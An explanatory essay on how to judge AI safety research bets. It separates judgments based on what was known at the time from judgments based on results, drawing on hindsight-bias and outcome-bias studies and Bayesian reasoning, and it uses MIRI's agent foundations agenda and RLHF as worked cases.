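# Judging AI safety research bets by what was known and by what happened

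## What a research bet is and two ways to score it

AI safety researchers try to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm. Much of their work concerns systems that nobody has built yet, so they choose problems partly by guessing what those systems will be like and how they will arrive. Researchers who expect a sudden jump to AI far beyond human ability choose different problems from those who expect years of visible upheaval first. Either group may spend a decade on work that matters only if its guess was right.

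A research bet is a commitment of people, money or time to research whose value depends on an uncertain fact or scenario. Its decisive scenario is the future situation in which the research should prove useful. For example, if a team spends five years on methods for controlling an AI system whose abilities increase sharply within a week, the decisive scenario is that some AI system does improve that abruptly. The methods may be useless in most other scenarios.

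There are two ways to score such a bet. The ex ante score judges it by the evidence, probabilities and alternatives available when the team made it. The ex post score judges it by what it caused. Decision analysts, who study choice under uncertainty, treat this distinction as basic. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) quotes one of them, Ward Edwards, who held that every real decision is a bet and that a verdict on it "must depend on the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome". Baron and Hershey argue that information that arrives only after a decision has no bearing on the decision's quality, although it can sometimes give an outsider a clue to what the decision maker knew.

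The ex ante score depends on both the evidence available at the time and the alternatives. If the evidence supported odds of one in ten and a team acted as if the odds were nine in ten, sincerely believing those odds does not improve its score. A bet with some positive value can also score badly if the same people could have made a better one with the same resources.

*Winning Isn't the Only Thing* (2026), a column in Amstat News by the statistician Mark Otto, describes a series of measurements that jumps to a new level at the fiftieth step. A forecaster who sees only the past keeps tracking the old level for a few steps and then catches up. A curve fitted afterwards to all the data rises smoothly through the jump, which makes the jump look predictable. People make real decisions from the forecaster's position, where even a sound method will lag when the world changes. Marking the forecaster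 down for doing worse than the fitted curve means judging with information the forecaster could not have had.

### Forecast, decision and result

A research bet involves a forecast, a decision and a result, which need separate tests, although people often treat them as one thing. "AI will take off fast" is a forecast, "so we study X" is a decision, and "X helped" is a claim about a result. A forecast is tested against what happens, and the forecaster's stated probability matters as much as the direction. A decision has to be better than the other options open at the time. A result has to be better than what would have happened if nobody had done the work.

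Almost any combination of the three is possible. Fast takeoff could happen and X could prove useless against it, or X could help for a reason its inventors never considered even if fast takeoff never happens. Someone could also think fast takeoff unlikely and still be right to study it, because a small chance of a large enough benefit can justify the work.

Takeoff here means the transition from present AI to AI vastly more capable than people. A fast takeoff is abrupt, with little AI-driven change in the world beforehand. In a slow takeoff, weaker AI transforms the economy for some years before vastly superhuman AI exists. Some writers call these "hard" and "soft" takeoff. *MIRI Conversations: Technology Forecasting and Gradualism* uses these terms in its account of a 2021 debate between two AI safety researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that takeoff would be hard, and Paul Christiano,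 who argued that it would be soft.

The terms "fast takeoff" and "slow takeoff" are confusing because people define them differently. According to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history and likely course of AI, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used them for clock time, with a fast takeoff lasting minutes to days and a slow one lasting decades or centuries. A transition of two or three years would be "moderate" on Bostrom's scale, but it could count as slow for Christiano, whose test compares how quickly world economic output doubles at successive stages. The essay *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that readers will predictably take "slow takeoff" to mean longer timelines, even though a slow takeoff might end at an earlier date than a fast one.

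### The expected value of a bet

To compare bets before anyone knows which scenario will come, one adds up what each bet would do in every scenario and weights each contribution by how likely that scenario is:

Expected value = the sum, over all scenarios, of (probability of the scenario) × (difference the work makes in that scenario)

The "difference the work makes" in a scenario is the chance of a good outcome if the team does the work, minus the chance if it does not. Scenarios in which things go well either way, or badly either way, contribute nothing, however probable they are.

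Suppose a funder can pay for only one of two projects that cost the same. Slow takeoff has a probability of 0.9, and work aimed at it would raise the chance of a good outcome by 0.1 percentage points. Fast takeoff has a probability of 0.1, and work aimed at it would raise that chance by 2 percentage points. For simplicity, neither project has any effect in the other's scenario.

| Project | Probability of its scenario | Rise in the chance of a good outcome there | Expected value |
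|---|---|---|---|
| Work on slow takeoff | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| Work on fast takeoff | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.002 |

The fast-takeoff project is worth more than twice as much, even though its scenario has only a 10% chance of happening. A funder can therefore expect a slow takeoff and still fund work on fast takeoff without contradiction. Someone who later calls the grant a mistake because takeoff was slow is confusing the decision with the forecast, which gave slow takeoff a 90% chance and did well.

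These numbers are made up, but the conclusion holds over a wide range of probabilities. With the two effects held fixed, the fast-takeoff project stays ahead until the probability of fast takeoff drops below about 5%. One in ten is also not an especially high estimate. Christiano, who defended slow takeoff in the 2021 debate, still gave fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. At those odds, the fast-takeoff project would be worth ten times as much as the other.

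The result is more sensitive to the size of the effect. If the work would raise the chance of a good outcome by half a percentage point instead of two, its value falls to 0.0005 and the slow-takeoff project scores higher. Any argument of this form is weak here, because nobody can measure how much a piece of theory would help in a situation that has never occurred. An enthusiast can always justify a favored project by assuming a larger effect. The formula therefore does not settle disputes about research bets, but the two sides can use it to find which number they should be arguing about.

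A rise of two percentage points means that, even in a world with fast takeoff, the work changes the outcome in about two cases out of a hundred. Such a world has a one-in-ten chance, so the project makes the decisive difference about one time in 500. For the slow-takeoff project, the figure is about one in 1,100. Both could be excellent uses of money if the stakes are high enough, but a person who waits for a visible success before calling either of them a good bet will almost certainly never see one.

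### Good and bad decisions, good and bad results

Because chance affects results, good and bad decisions can each turn out well or badly, and the Amstat News column names all four combinations. Other sources use everyday examples. Nextgov's *Good decision, bad outcome* (2022) uses an umbrella when the forecast is a 95% chance of rain, and Decision Education Foundation's *Decision Chain* uses a driver who goes a year without insurance.

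| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| **Good decision** | Deserved win: a commuter takes the umbrella and it rains | Bad beat: the commuter takes the umbrella and carries it around all day under a clear sky |
| **Bad decision** | Dumb luck: the driver goes uninsured for a year and has no accident | Just deserts: the driver goes uninsured, crashes and pays for everything |

It is natural to read the table by column, judging a decision by whether things went well. Poker players call this habit "resulting", and psychologists have since observed it in experiments. A decision analyst reads by row, judging the decision by what was known when it was made. The fast-takeoff project from the example, if takeoff turns out to be slow, belongs in the same cell as the umbrella on the dry day. A hiring case from Nextgov also belongs there and is closer to research. Zeckhauser, the colleague from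 whom the article's writer picked up the phrase "good decision, bad outcome", would normally press his department to make an offer to the strongest candidate, even though the very best candidates often turned the offer down.

Assigning a real case to its row can be hard. The Amstat News column describes a programme that used a statistical model to help set duck-hunting rules. In a dry year with few ponds and few ducks, the model surprisingly prescribed another generous hunting season. A heavy harvest in a poor year would also have given the model's built-in learning component a lot of information. The technical team went along with the prescription, mainly to keep regulators and hunters committed to the method. It later found out that none of the regulators had taken the full season on offer, so the restraint came at a stage the team had not controlled. Otto, who tells the story, does not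 decide whether this was a deserved win or dumb luck. The good result did not help settle the question, and he thinks good outcomes deserve the same audit as bad ones.

### Two real bets

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, says it began in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI and shifted around 2003 to the alignment problem, which is how to make such AI act in people's interests. From 2013 it concentrated on agent foundations, which is mathematical and philosophical research on what ideal reasoning and agency are, meant to help build or align AI. In *MIRI's New Technical Research Agenda*, Soares (2015) presents the agenda's problems as ones that researchers must solve before anyone can build reliably aligned smarter-than-human systems. The agenda text in *MIRI posts its technical research agenda* includes how to specify beneficial goals formally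 and how to ensure that an AI agent cooperates with programmers who want to correct it.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's ratings of its outputs. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people compare pairs of video clips one or two seconds long and fitted a second model to predict which clip a person would prefer. They then trained a simulated robot or game player to behave in ways the second model predicted people would prefer. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. They said they were motivated partly by concern about misalignment between human values and the objectives of AI systems. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) credits the technique with enabling the success of ChatGPT and says it is now one of several components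 in the later stages of training a language model.

The two bets had very different results. RLHF went into products that many people use, so it clearly had effects, but people disagree about whether those effects were good for safety and how much of them would have happened anyway. Agent foundations has not led to a comparable product. MIRI has since moved its main effort to policy and public communication, but what we can infer from that move about the original choice is a separate question from whether the research has succeeded so far. We can't infer either bet's ex ante score directly from its results.

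### Why the score matters

The distinction matters most immediately to funders. In the comments on MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a reader asked which past projects had been home runs, which failures the organisation considered justifiable given what it knew at the time, and what the record showed about the team's competence for future work. A MIRI employee, giving a personal opinion, described one ambitious research push as "absolutely the right bet" and said it had resulted in essentially nothing. Both statements can be true. But a donor can check what a project produced much more easily than whether it was the right bet, and every organisation with a failed project has a motive to say that it was, so a defence based on what was known at the time is of little use to a funder if outsiders can't examine it.

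Scoring by results alone also discourages valuable work on unlikely scenarios. In the running example, a funder who backs only the kind of work whose scenario usually occurs would choose the slow-takeoff project and give up more than half of the available value. Researchers who wanted a good record would favour likely scenarios and visible products, leaving too few people working on improbable dangers, even where that work was worth the most.

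A similar distinction applies to how much we trust researchers. A researcher who studied fast takeoff and then saw a slow one may have forecast badly, or may have given fast takeoff a 10% chance all along. Only a bad forecast would be a reason to discount the researcher's next one, but readers who don't check which it was will treat both cases alike.

How people score a bet also affects what they learn from it. After a bad beat, it makes sense to keep the method that produced the decision. Dumb luck is more dangerous because the method should change, but success encourages people to repeat it. The poker player Annie Duke, whose story opens the Amstat News column, learned among professionals who went over difficult hands together. Their rule was to describe the situation without revealing what they had done or how the hand had ended, so the others had to judge the play before they knew who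 won. For projects, the column recommends a shared log of what people knew and when they knew it. If a research group writes down its probabilities and the options it turned down, later judges have something to score besides the outcome.

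## How knowing the outcome distorts judgment

To score a bet ex ante, a judge has to set aside what happened afterwards, and most people do this badly. Once people know the outcome, they overestimate how predictable it was (hindsight bias). They also rate the same decision as better or worse because of how it turned out (outcome bias).

Suppose a foundation records in a file that a project has a 20% chance of working, then funds it, and the project works. Alice reviews the grant without seeing the file. She says any competent person would have given the project a 60% chance, and she gives the grant the same mark she would give any 60% gamble, even one that failed. She shows hindsight bias but not outcome bias. Ben reads the file and accepts the 20%, so he shows no hindsight bias, but he shows outcome bias because he gives the grant a higher mark than he would have if the project had failed.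 Showing Alice the file would correct her mistake but wouldn't correct Ben's, since he has already read it.

Baron and Hershey point out that in real life both errors can happen at once. A reviewer who avoids one may still make the other, since people's scores on tests of different cognitive biases correlate only weakly (Berthet, 2021, *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases*).

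### Hindsight bias

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the original paper, describes the classic experiments from 1975. Students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, then estimated the probability of each of four possible endings. One group read only the passage. Each of the other four groups also read a sentence presenting a different ending as what had really happened, so three of those groups received false information.

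Readers who were not told the outcome gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while readers told that the British had won gave it 57.2%. Readers falsely told that the Gurkhas had won gave that outcome 38.4%, compared with 21.3% among readers not told the outcome. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment with different events and groups, which allowed 24 such comparisons. In all 24, readers gave an outcome a higher probability when told it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

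The ending also changed how relevant readers found the facts in the passage, which they rated on a seven-point scale. One fact was that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. In one group of students, those who thought the British had won rated it 5.78 on average, those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11, and those given no ending rated it 4.28. So a person who knows how a story ended will see different facts as the ones that mattered, and will probably think those facts stood out at the time.

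Fischhoff admits that some of this could be legitimate learning. If a judge has seen four wars of this kind and the Gurkhas won two of them, news of another Gurkha victory should raise the estimate for the next war. But learning doesn't explain the results of his other experiments. In one, he asked students to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, and they still gave the reported ending a probability 9.2 points higher than students who didn't know it. In another, students guessed how uninformed students had answered, and their guesses for the reported ending were 8.7 points too high.

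People also misremember their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Two weeks to six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their answers. The probabilities they recalled were too high for events they believed had happened and too low for events they believed had not.

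Attempts to repeat the 1975 work have had mixed results. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment that asks people to answer as if they did not know the ending, and found an effect of d = 0.60 with 890 participants. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of answers within the groups. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. Chen and colleagues also repeated a 1977 experiment on how people judge scientific findings, and FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* lists the result as a success, with 608 participants and d = 0.40.

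Seda and colleagues' 2025 preprint, *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the 1975 experiment with 431 people in Brazil but found no difference between the informed and uninformed groups. The pooled effect across all comparisons was only 0.12. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists a second failed replication from 2024, but the result it quotes matches the Brazilian one almost word for word, so the two may describe the same data.

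Evidence for hindsight bias extends beyond this one design. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's review of the field, reports the bias in many experimental and real-world settings, including medical diagnosis and the evaluation of patents. The size of the bias is much less certain than its existence, so subtracting, say, ten points from a remembered probability wouldn't reliably correct it.

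### Outcome bias

Baron and Hershey isolated outcome bias by telling people the probabilities, so that learning the result gave them no relevant new information. In their first experiment, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions. In one case, a 55-year-old man had stopped working because of a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician went ahead with the operation. Students rated the decision on a scale from 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite choice inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. When the patient made the decision himself, the averages were 1.00 and 0.75.

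Across all the matched pairs, students rated successes an average of 0.70 of a point higher than failures. This probably understates the effect, because each student saw both versions of a case and many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but all seven still gave higher marks to successes.

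A later experiment used monetary gambles, which give raters less reason to suspect that the decider had extra information. A man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300, and a fair roulette wheel settled the gamble. On a scale from 30 to −30, raters gave his choice to gamble 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. They also judged him by what the option he rejected would have paid. Taking the safe $200 scored 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. Similarly, a research team's choice of topic may look worse because a rival approach took off, even to a judge who estimates the original odds correctly.

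Twenty students are a small sample, so Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) ran a preregistered replication, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, fixing the hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. They recruited 707 people online and kept 692. Each participant read only one version of the heart case, in which either the physician or the patient decided and the operation either succeeded or failed, so nobody could copy an earlier answer. This was also closer to ordinary life, where someone judging a decision sees only one outcome.

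| Who decided | Average rating after success | Average rating after failure | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

The 95% confidence intervals were 0.94 to 1.26 for the physician and 0.62 to 0.93 for the patient. These effects are large, but they are hard to compare with the 1988 figures because the design changed. Aiyer and colleagues also note that they tested only one scenario. Before rating the decision, participants had to answer correctly whether the operation had succeeded, and some may have taken that as a hint that the result should count in their rating.

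The answers about whether outcomes should count were very different from those of 1988. On a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes), the four groups averaged between 4.13 and 4.49. Only 44 people answered 1 or 2, and they still rated the decision at 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure, an effect of 0.64 with a wide interval of 0.21 to 1.08. (The paper's discussion of limitations describes these 44 as people who thought outcomes important, which contradicts its results.) Most people therefore did not accept that outcomes should be ignored, and the few who did were still influenced by them. A funder who asks a panel to ignore results can't assume that the panel agrees.

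Neither of these studies included people who rated the decision without knowing its outcome, so neither shows whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them. Damnjanović, Ilić and colleagues (2019) added that comparison in *Refinement of Outcome Bias Measurement in the Parental Decision-Making Context*, in which 46 parents rated other parents' childcare decisions. In some of the dilemmas, good outcomes changed the ratings more than bad ones did. The sample is small, but the finding is a reason to examine praise for successful bets as closely as blame for failed ones.

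Knowing the outcome probably distorts scientists' judgment of research too. Aiyer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which peer reviewers received one of two manuscripts, identical except that one reported a positive result and the other reported no effect. Reviewers were more likely to recommend publishing the positive version.

### When a result is fair evidence

The majority in the 2023 replication had a point, because judges often can't see what the decider knew, and the outcome then gives them some evidence about the decision. *Judgment by outcomes* (Hershey and Baron, 1992) examines when such judgments are justified and criticises other research for failing to show that judging by outcomes is a bias at all. Hershey and Baron had already argued in 1988 that a judge who doesn't know what probabilities the decider had in mind can reasonably suppose that an outcome was more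 probable if it occurred than if it did not. After a space-shuttle accident, for example, a judge with no other information can sensibly start from the hypothesis that someone made a bad decision.

In a field where failure is normal, one failed research programme is weak evidence of bad judgment. Suppose half of the programmes in such a field are well chosen, and 30% of those succeed, compared with 10% of the others. A judge who knows only that a programme succeeded should raise their estimate of the chance that it was well chosen from 50% to 75%. A failure should lower that estimate only to about 44%, because most well-chosen programmes fail too.

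*Judgment by Outcomes* (Lipshitz, 1995) replied that this argument is a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, the fallacy of reasoning from "good decisions bring good results" and "the result was good" to "the decision was good". A good result doesn't prove that the decision was good, but it is evidence of it whenever good decisions succeed more often than bad ones. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more often they succeed. Lipshitz's objection therefore applies to a judge who treats one success as settling the matter, but not to one who raises the probability that the decision was good from 50% to 75%.

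A research programme's result is fair evidence about the original decision when the team kept its reasons or early findings private. It is also useful when the same people make a long series of similar bets. Baron and Hershey compare this to drawing cards from a deck of unknown composition, where the player learns something about the next card from each draw. The result should count for more when the decision-maker has a motive to misreport what they knew, as anyone seeking another grant does.

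An outcome provides almost no evidence about the quality of a decision when the judge can read the team's reasoning and the result depended on something nobody could have known. MIRI published its technical agenda, so a judge can assess the argument for agent foundations directly. The lack of a product since then adds little to that assessment, though it would be stronger evidence about any choices MIRI made for unpublished reasons.

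A bad result can also lead reviewers to notice an option that the team overlooked. Criticizing the team for missing it is fair if the option was visible at the time, but it would be equally fair if the project had succeeded. Reviewers who look for missed options only after failures are choosing which teams to scrutinize based on their results.

### "It was obvious" and "it was reasonable at the time"

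Deep learning trains large neural networks on large amounts of data. In 2013, someone could have been confident that it would keep improving and still very unsure whether it would be the route to smarter-than-human AI, or whether mathematical work on ideal agents would be of little use for systems built that way. A critic of agent foundations might combine these claims by saying that deep learning's success was obvious by 2013 and that MIRI should have worked on neural networks instead.

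Each claim needs support from documents written at the time. One researcher having predicted the whole sequence doesn't show that it was obvious, since among many forecasters a few will be right about almost anything. The critic has to show that well-informed people commonly held the view, or that the public evidence was strong enough that they should have. Hindsight can also affect which evidence the critic chooses, as the ratings of the Gurkha passage showed. Readers in 2012 saw that year's famous neural-network result among many other promising results, some of which led nowhere, though it now looks like an unmistakable signal.

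People tend to remember warnings that came true and forget those that did not. Someone who lists twenty possible AI failures, each with a 10% chance, should expect about two to happen. An audience that remembers only those two will think the forecaster is unusually skilled, although the forecaster did no better than the stated odds. Vague warnings benefit most, because "there will be a security failure" eventually comes true for nearly any system. People who correctly say that a danger is minor get little credit, because their view seems obvious afterwards.

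Computer security professionals complain about this pattern, but its strength in AI safety is hard to judge without a full count of the warnings. The pattern is a reason to count a forecaster's misses as well as hits before trusting them, and to ask whether a predicted failure appeared in realistic systems or only in a toy demonstration. It does not show that any particular warning is wrong.

The opposite mistake is to excuse every failed bet as reasonable at the time. That claim needs the same standard of proof as the claim that the failure was obvious in advance. The bettor should be able to say what evidence supported the bet, roughly what odds it justified, and why the other options looked worse. If there is no record of any of this, the ex ante score is unknown rather than good by default, and the result may be some of the best evidence left.

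Honest bettors can also misremember their own past views, as the people who forecast Nixon's trips did. Learning may contribute to this. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes a 2023 study by Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur in which hindsight bias appeared together with better estimates of new cases. If that carries over to research, people who learned a lot from the success of deep learning may struggle to recall how uncertain they once were.

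### Rebuilding what people knew

*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* reports that warning judges about hindsight bias has no discernible effect. A better-known remedy is to consider the alternative, which means writing down how events could have gone differently before estimating how likely the real outcome was. Fischhoff's account gives a reason to expect this to help. He compares hindsight to solving a maze backwards, which hides the places where someone starting at the entrance could have got lost. But his review says only that helping people reconstruct past perspectives "might help". *Hindsight Bias in Forensic Mental Health Novices and Experts* (Weber, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) is more positive and describes debiasing strategies as effective in various areas.

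Aiyer and colleagues cite an experiment in which people showed less outcome bias after their attention was drawn to the decision maker's intentions. They also recommend outcome blinding, where reviewers assess a study without seeing its results. A funder could do the same with old grant proposals by removing the names and asking outsiders which ones deserved money. This won't work for deep learning because everyone knows it succeeded, so the judge has to work out what was known earlier from sources written at the time.

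The judge should first identify when the decision was made. A long programme usually involves several decisions, because each renewal is a new bet made with newer evidence. The judge should therefore score agent foundations research in 2013 separately from the same research in 2017. For each date, the judge lists what else the team could have done with the same people and money.

The judge should next collect documents written before that date, and should choose the rule for collecting them before reading any. The rule could be "every survey of AI researchers and every published critique of the agenda from the two years before the decision". "Papers that foresaw the importance of neural networks" would be a bad rule because it uses the outcome to select the evidence. The collection should include documents by critics and rival researchers as well as by the team. For example, a published 2017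 assessment of MIRI's research shows what an informed outsider thought before the later results were known. Web pages change, so the judge should use archived copies where possible. Interviews can help locate documents, but a probability that someone remembers years later is poor evidence of what they believed at the time.

Old research agendas may leave out a team's private doubts, because people write them partly to recruit colleagues and raise money. Emails and meeting notes can fill some of the gap if the team kept them and will share them.

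This usually produces a range of defensible probabilities, which is often enough to judge the decision. In the funder's example from the previous section, work on fast takeoff was the better choice if the chance of fast takeoff was more than about 5%. If the documents support probabilities from 10% to 30%, the judge can approve that choice without choosing one, provided that the assumed effects of the two projects are also defensible. If they support probabilities from 2% to 10%, neither the documents nor learning how takeoff went would settle whether the funder chose well.

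## Telling bad luck from bad judgment

Even a judge who avoids hindsight bias and outcome bias may learn little from one result, because when most bets fail, a failure is weak evidence about anyone's judgment. The judge can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to calculate how much one result should change their view and how many results they would need to tell bad luck from bad judgment.

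### What one result reveals

Suppose good judges choose research bets that succeed 10% of the time, and poor judges choose bets that succeed 5% of the time. A funder who knows nothing else about a researcher, Carol, gives her a 50% chance of being a good judge. Her project then fails. Good judges fail 90% of the time and poor judges 95%, so the funder's new estimate is

(0.5 × 0.90) ÷ (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.486, or 48.6%.

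If the project had succeeded, the new estimate would have been

(0.5 × 0.10) ÷ (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.667, or 66.7%.

The difference comes from the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. A success is twice as probable if Carol is a good judge (0.10 ÷ 0.05 = 2), so it doubles the odds that she is one. A failure is almost equally probable either way (0.90 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.947), so it barely changes the odds. Ten failures in a row would still leave her with a 37% chance of being a good judge, and a single success would cancel out about thirteen failures.

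A funder might want odds of 20 to 1 before calling anyone a good judge. When bets are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, so the logarithms add. Each bet by a good judge has a 10% chance of adding ln 2, or 0.693, and a 90% chance of adding ln 0.947, or −0.054. The average gain is about 0.0207 per bet, so the expected total reaches ln 20, or about 3.00, after about 145 bets. Showing that a poor judge is poor, at the same odds, takes about 179 bets.

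Even 145 bets might not be enough, because that figure is an average. The funder would need to see at least 15 successes among them, and a good judge gets that many slightly less than half the time. A researcher who starts a major project every three years will finish only about a dozen in a career.

The success rates are made up, and the number of bets needed depends heavily on them. If good judges succeed 30% of the time and poor judges 10%, as in the previous section's example, about 20 bets are enough to tell them apart. A single failure can also be strong evidence when good judges rarely fail. If good judges succeed at some routine task 95% of the time and poor judges only half the time, one failure lowers the probability that someone is a good judge from 50% to 9%.

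### The comparison with poker

In 2026 one writer on AI safety used poker to reach a similar conclusion, that apparent success or failure is weak evidence of how skilled someone is. By this writer's figures, a strong professional's edge over a merely competent player is about 5% of the money wagered, and luck matters far more than skill over fewer than roughly 100,000 hands. Trying to make AI go well should be even harder, because humanity will go through the arrival of powerful AI only once, even the best forecasters' accuracy falls toward chance beyond a few years, and much of the work involves political trade-offs on which people have conflicting loyalties. The writer therefore advises funding a wide range of projects, including some that most people find unpromising, and sticking with them for years without reacting to early signs.

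The calculation supports the conclusion about failure, as long as failure is normal for that kind of bet. It gives less support to the conclusion about success. A success doubles the odds, which falls far short of 20 to 1 but is a much bigger change than a failure produces.

The 5% edge also separates a strong professional from a competent player, which is an unusually fine distinction. The same writer says most poker skill is basic competence, such as folding weak hands and betting strong ones, so a reckless player should stand out much sooner. Funders probably need to tell careful researchers from reckless ones more often than they need to tell very good ones from excellent ones.

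A poker coach doesn't have to judge a player by winnings alone, because watching one hand can be enough to see that the player called a large bet with terrible cards. A research project similarly leaves a record to judge, including a proposal, rejected options, proofs or experiments, and replies to critics. The claim that researchers can't tell when to change direction is therefore too strong. Someone who proves that a method cannot work has good reason to drop it after a single result.

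Signals of progress can mislead when people choose them because they are easy to read. American officials in the Vietnam War tracked casualties, sorties and kill ratios, and these figures improved while the United States was losing. That is a reason to choose signals carefully, but a funder who ignored them all would keep paying for hopeless projects along with slow ones.

### Chance and ignorance

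The bets discussed so far have been like lottery tickets, but many research bets are not. If nobody has tossed a coin yet, no amount of study will tell Carol how it will land. If someone has already tossed it and covered it, the result is fixed, but Carol doesn't know it. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty aleatory and the second epistemic. Carol should give heads a 50% chance in both cases.

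Whether deep learning can lead to general AI, meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, mostly had a fixed answer in 2013, even though nobody knew it. Money and hardware affect when it might happen, but they don't change what large networks can learn from enough data. People still dispute whether deep learning will get there without further ideas, but it has gone much further than most of them expected in 2013.

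Bad luck can partly excuse a mistake about a fact of this kind. If the evidence in 2013 supported even odds and a team bet at even odds, the team could be wrong without having judged badly. Its bad luck was in the evidence available to it. However, a judge should ask two questions about the covered coin that would make no sense for the untossed one.

Whether a bet shows bad judgment depends partly on how easily the bettor could have learned more first. Suppose Carol stakes $100 at even odds on a coin covered by a hand, when she could have paid $1 to look before choosing a side. Guessing has an expected gain of zero and looking has a gain of $99, so guessing was a bad decision even if she guessed right. In MIRI's case, looking would have meant spending more time reading about neural networks or experimenting with them. One commentator who took deep learning seriously early on says he had no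 special immunity to groupthink and credits his success to following the research much more closely than Yudkowsky did. One correct forecaster doesn't show that the answer was obvious, but his account suggests that a team could have learned something by looking.

A judge should also ask how many projects depended on the same fact. If a funder backs 100 projects, each with an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that all of them fail is about 0.003%. If all 100 instead depend on one fact that has a 10% chance of being true, the chance that all of them fail is at least 90%. Those 100 failures should count as one instance of bad luck or bad judgment, because the funder made only one bet. Many AI safety projects rest on the same few guesses about what advanced AI will be like, so a funder would struggle to find 145 independent bets across the whole field, let alone in one person's career.

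### Signs that need no outcome

Since results reveal so little, looking for faults in the decision itself is usually more informative. Nate Soares, who has led MIRI, made a related point about the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, after which many people in the effective altruism movement blamed themselves for their ties to it. He described a gambler who bets on 32, sees the wheel stop at 23, and says he should have bet on 23. The gambler couldn't have known that, and would learn more by noticing that roulette loses money on average whatever the number. Soares thought it even better to find the moments when the gambler could have noticed this, such as when his partner tried to explain expected value, or when he suppressed a qualm just before betting.

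"MIRI should have worked on neural networks" may be hindsight, like saying "I should have bet 23" after 23 wins. To make the criticism useful, a critic has to identify when MIRI could have known better. A judge can check for four faults without knowing how the bet turned out.

The most obvious sign of bad judgment is that the team ignored evidence it had or could easily have obtained. Disagreeing with critics doesn't count as ignoring them, so the judge should check whether the team replied to the strongest objections and whether its reply addressed them.

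The team may also have failed to state a probability. "A long shot" could mean a 20% chance or a 0.1% chance, which justify very different budgets. A rough number is enough to compare the bet with other options. If the team gives rough numbers for many bets, outsiders can also check its calibration, which is whether the things it calls 10% likely happen about 10% of the time.

A team that never set a condition for stopping can always say that success needs a few more years. A condition could be as simple as "we will reconsider if no outside researcher has used our results within five years". Even a funder that promises a decade of support can write down in advance what would justify a second decade.

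Finally, the team may have overlooked a better alternative that was visible at the time. If the team considered it and gave reasons for rejecting it, the judge has to assess those reasons instead.

None of these faults proves that a bet was bad. A careless team can pick a good project, and small nonprofits often don't write things down. But a team with all four faults has little basis for blaming bad luck alone.

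### MIRI's case for agent foundations

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led technical AI safety work at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of the field, published his assessment of "highly reliable agent design", MIRI's name for the core of agent foundations. This research aimed to produce a complete and principled account of how an AI system should reason and make decisions. Its problems included how a system should assign probabilities to mathematical claims that would take too long to prove, and how it could reason reliably about a more powerful successor that it couldn't simulate.

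Dewey reconstructed MIRI's argument as follows. People may be unable to correct an advanced AI system once it becomes capable enough. If its designers don't understand how such a system should reason, they will probably make many mistakes, and even minor ones could lead to catastrophe. So they should develop that understanding first.

Soares called this a decent summary but changed the part about minor mistakes. He meant choices that look small early in the design but later make a system extremely hard to align. He compared them to a decision in the early 1970s about how the programming language C marks the end of a piece of text, which still causes security flaws. He also explained that MIRI expected better understanding to help with many failures at once, and did not match each piece of theory to a particular failure.

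Dewey agreed that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfactory, and that basic science has often led to important discoveries that would have been hard to predict. But he doubted that this theory would apply to real systems, and he had found no case in which anyone had used a complete theory of this kind to design a working AI system or fix one. Open Philanthropy had also arranged for seven computer science professors, a graduate student and its own technical advisers to review five MIRI papers. It concluded that the research had little potential to reduce risk compared with other technical work, although it called this conclusion especially tentative.

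Dewey recognised that the reviews were imperfect evidence. He thought MIRI's work on decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy, yet few professional philosophers had taken it up, so good work from outside academia could go unnoticed. He still gave more weight to the lack of interest among AI researchers, partly because some of them had embraced other problems MIRI proposed.

He also thought a better alternative was to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. He based this view heavily on Christiano's writing. If such training worked, agent foundations would have little left to add.

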